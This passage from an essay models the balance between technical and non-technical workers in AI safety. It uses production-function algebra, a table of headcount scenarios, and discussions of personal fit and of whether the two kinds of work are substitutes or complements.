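To get from headcounts to a view about the right balance, you have to assume something about how the two kinds of work combine. Let T be the number of technical people and G the number of non-technical people. A simple assumption is:

value = T^a × G^(1−a)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much technical work matters. If a is 0.7, having 1% more technical people raises value by about 0.7%, and having 1% more non-technical people raises it by about 0.3%.

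One more technical person adds a × value / T, and one more non-technical person adds (1 − a) × value / G. If the first amount is larger, moving someone into technical work raises the total value. The split is best when the two amounts are equal, which happens when the technical share, T / (T + G), equals a. With 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, the present split is best only if a is about 0.55.

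Dividing the first marginal value by the second gives the relative value of one more technical person:

relative value = [a / (1 − a)] × (G / T)

If a is 0.7, one more technical person adds 1.9 times as much as one more non-technical person. If a is 0.3, they add 0.36 times as much. The result also depends on which headcount you use:

| Headcount | Value of a at which the split is right | Relative value if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 |
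|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 technical, 500 non-technical | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| 900 technical, 500 non-technical (technical staff undercounted) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 445 technical, 660 non-technical (operations and field-building moved) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

When a is 0.3 or 0.7, all three headcounts favour the same kind of work. But when a is 0.5, moving operations staff to the other list reverses the answer. Someone who thinks the two kinds of work matter about equally should be very cautious about choosing a career based on these numbers.

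The exact split may also matter less than people debating it suggest. If a is 0.7, the ideal split of 1,100 people is 770 technical and 330 non-technical. Moving 170 people to reach it would raise total value by only 5%, as much as recruiting 56 people in the present proportions. If a is 0.3, moving 270 people to reach the ideal split would raise total value by 13%, as much as recruiting about 144. Even these gains assume that everyone who moves is as good at the new work as at the old.

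The model also applies to governance staff. If the work of researchers and advocates combines in the same way, the present split of 202.5 researchers to 55.75 advocates is best only if research has an exponent of 0.78. This would mean that 1% more researchers does more than three times as much good as 1% more advocates. That is possible, but people who defend the present balance should be able to explain why they believe it.

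Nobody has measured *a*, and AI progress could raise or lower it. Kairos and Constellation think the field already has more good ideas than it can put into practice, and that AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. Both would lower *a*. But early automation could also raise *a* for the next few years, because human research would have to happen soon to be useful at all.

### Personal fit

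The model treats people as interchangeable within each group, but most people are much better at one kind of work than the other. Suppose someone would be as productive as k average technical people in a technical job, and of average productivity in a non-technical one. Technical work is the better choice for them if k times the relative value is above 1.

With the original headcount and a = 0.3, someone three times as good at technical work as at non-technical work should still choose technical work, but barely, because the break-even point is 2.8 times. If a is 0.7, they should choose technical work even if they are only a little more than half as good at it.

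It seems quite common for a person to be two or three times as good at one kind of work as another. An excellent programmer who dreads meetings could easily be three times as useful in research as in advocacy. Fit can outweigh even a large imbalance in the field for such people, but the balance matters much more for someone who is about equally good at both.

People often don't know what they are good at until they try it. One technical researcher nearly turned down a job running a student AI safety group in Cambridge, then took it planning to return to research after a year. The researcher discovered a talent for leading organisations, went on to manage hiring and programmes at a larger one, and called the move at least ten times as good as the alternative. People whose experiments went badly are less likely to write about them, but this person risked a year at most.

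The same calculation can include working hours. Suppose someone is equally good at research and operations, and can choose between half-time research and a full-time operations job. If a is 0.7, each unit of full-time research is worth 1.9 times as much as a unit of full-time operations work. If b is 1.3, half-time research captures 41% of its full-time value, so it produces 79% as much as the operations job. If b is 0.7, it captures 62% and produces 20% more than the operations job. The better choice in this case therefore depends on how the value of research changes with hours worked.

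### Substitutes and complements

The formula T^a × G^(1−a) assumes that each kind of work makes the other more useful, but that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Two extreme assumptions lead to very different advice.

If technical and non-technical work are perfect substitutes, their total value is c × T + d × G, where T and G are the numbers of technical and non-technical people, and c and d are the value of one person in each group. One more technical person then adds c / d times as much as one more non-technical person. If c is larger, technical work is the better choice for everyone except people who are much better at something else. Headcounts would not help anyone choose a career, because the next technical person would add as much value after 600 others as after 6.

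If technical and non-technical work are strict complements, neither is useful without the other. If each technical person needs one non-technical person, value equals the number of technical people (T) or non-technical people (G), whichever is smaller. With 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, another technical person adds nothing until more than 100 non-technical people have joined. Personal fit doesn't change this, since even someone ten times as good at technical work would add nothing by doing it.

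Which group is short of people depends on the ratio the work requires, which a headcount doesn't measure. If each non-technical person can support two technical people, the field's 500 non-technical people could support 1,000 technical people, but there are only 600, so another non-technical person would add nothing.

A more general formula covers the cases in between:

relative value = [a / (1 − a)] × (G / T)^(1−r)

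When r is 1, the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. When r is 0, the formula is the same as before, and when r is below 0, the two kinds of work are harder to substitute for each other. If a is 0.7, the relative value is 2.3 when r is 1, 1.9 when r is 0 and 1.6 when r is −1. These values are close because the two groups are nearly the same size. Disagreements about a therefore matter more than disagreements about r, unless the two kinds of work are almost strict complements.

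Treating technical and non-technical work as strict complements can be realistic within a single organisation. Ten researchers can't start work if nobody has arranged their visas, and a visa specialist has nothing to do without researchers. Across the whole field, some substitution is possible, because a law and a technical safeguard can sometimes prevent the same harm.

The 500 non-technical people aren't interchangeable either. A policy researcher can't easily replace a head of operations, and neither might be able to judge a grant. The field could have too many policy researchers and too few advocates and managers at the same time, and a single total would hide both problems. Someone choosing a career learns more than the total shows by asking several employers which jobs they can't fill, what they have offered to pay and whom they have turned down.
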